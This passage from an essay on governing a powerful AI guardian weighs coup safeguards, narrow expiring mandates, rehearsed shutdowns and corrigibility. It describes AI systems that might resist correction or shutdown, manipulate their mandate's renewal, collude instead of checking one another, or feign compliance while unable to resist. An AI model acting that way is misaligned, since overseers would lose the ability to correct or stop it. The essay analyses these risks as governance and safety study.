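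Another reader objected that a leader could use fear of a coup to install allies as supervisors. The objection is serious because the dismissals at ACIP and the EPA show how easily a complaint about capture can be used to justify replacing a whole committee.

Another objection is that an AI trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also refuse legitimate corrections. If it had learned the wrong idea of legitimacy, people might be unable to change it. Davidson and colleagues reply that audits, monitoring and security against insiders reduce the danger from both ambitious people and disobedient AI. This reply is convincing for audits, but training an AI to resist its owners is riskier. An AI that merely declined an order would be much safer than one that acted to stop the person giving it.

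### A narrow mandate that runs out

People could instead accept a single guardian but limit it to one task, such as detecting engineered viruses, and have its authority expire every few years. Rost's imagined authority works roughly like this. A narrow task is easier to test, and an outsider who captured the virus list couldn't use it to ban a rival's paint stripper.

Renewal would be a real choice only if people could manage without the AI. After ten years, they might have closed their own laboratories and lost the staff who knew how to trace an outbreak. Texas couldn't let its medical board lapse for much the same reason, and the AI could become even harder to give up. Even if it threatened no one, the overseers would renew its mandate because they would be afraid to go without it.

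They could reduce this dependence by keeping a human inspectorate in working order and handing the job back to it for a month each year, one region at a time. These rehearsals would cost money and slightly increase the risk of missing a virus, but they would show whether people could still do the work and whether the AI handed over its records and controls when told to.

### What if the AI refuses?

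Every one of these designs relies on some assumption about how the AI will respond to correction:

| Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Locks and permissions that run out | The AI can't get round them, or chooses not to |
| Several AIs checking one another | Enough of them act against a faulty one instead of joining it |
| A decentralised network of monitors | The monitors disable faulty members and accept changes to the criteria |
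| Safeguards against coups | The AI refuses illegitimate orders but still lets legitimate overseers retrain it |
| A narrow, temporary mandate | The AI stops when the mandate ends and doesn't manipulate the renewal |

Rost notes that it is an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction and shutdown can be made corrigible, meaning that it accepts them. Using more AIs only shifts the problem, because some of them must accept correction or be willing to enforce it on the others.

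The alternative is to make resistance impossible, which is easier before the AI has much power. People can keep control of its electricity, its computer chips and the factories that make its robots. They would have to accept a less effective guardian, since an AI that needs permission to act will sometimes act too late.

Rehearsed shutdowns would give some evidence of whether an AI is willing to stop. A refusal would be a clear warning. But an AI that couldn't have resisted anyway has little to lose by cooperating, so its compliance would be much weaker evidence of what it would do once it controlled the robots.
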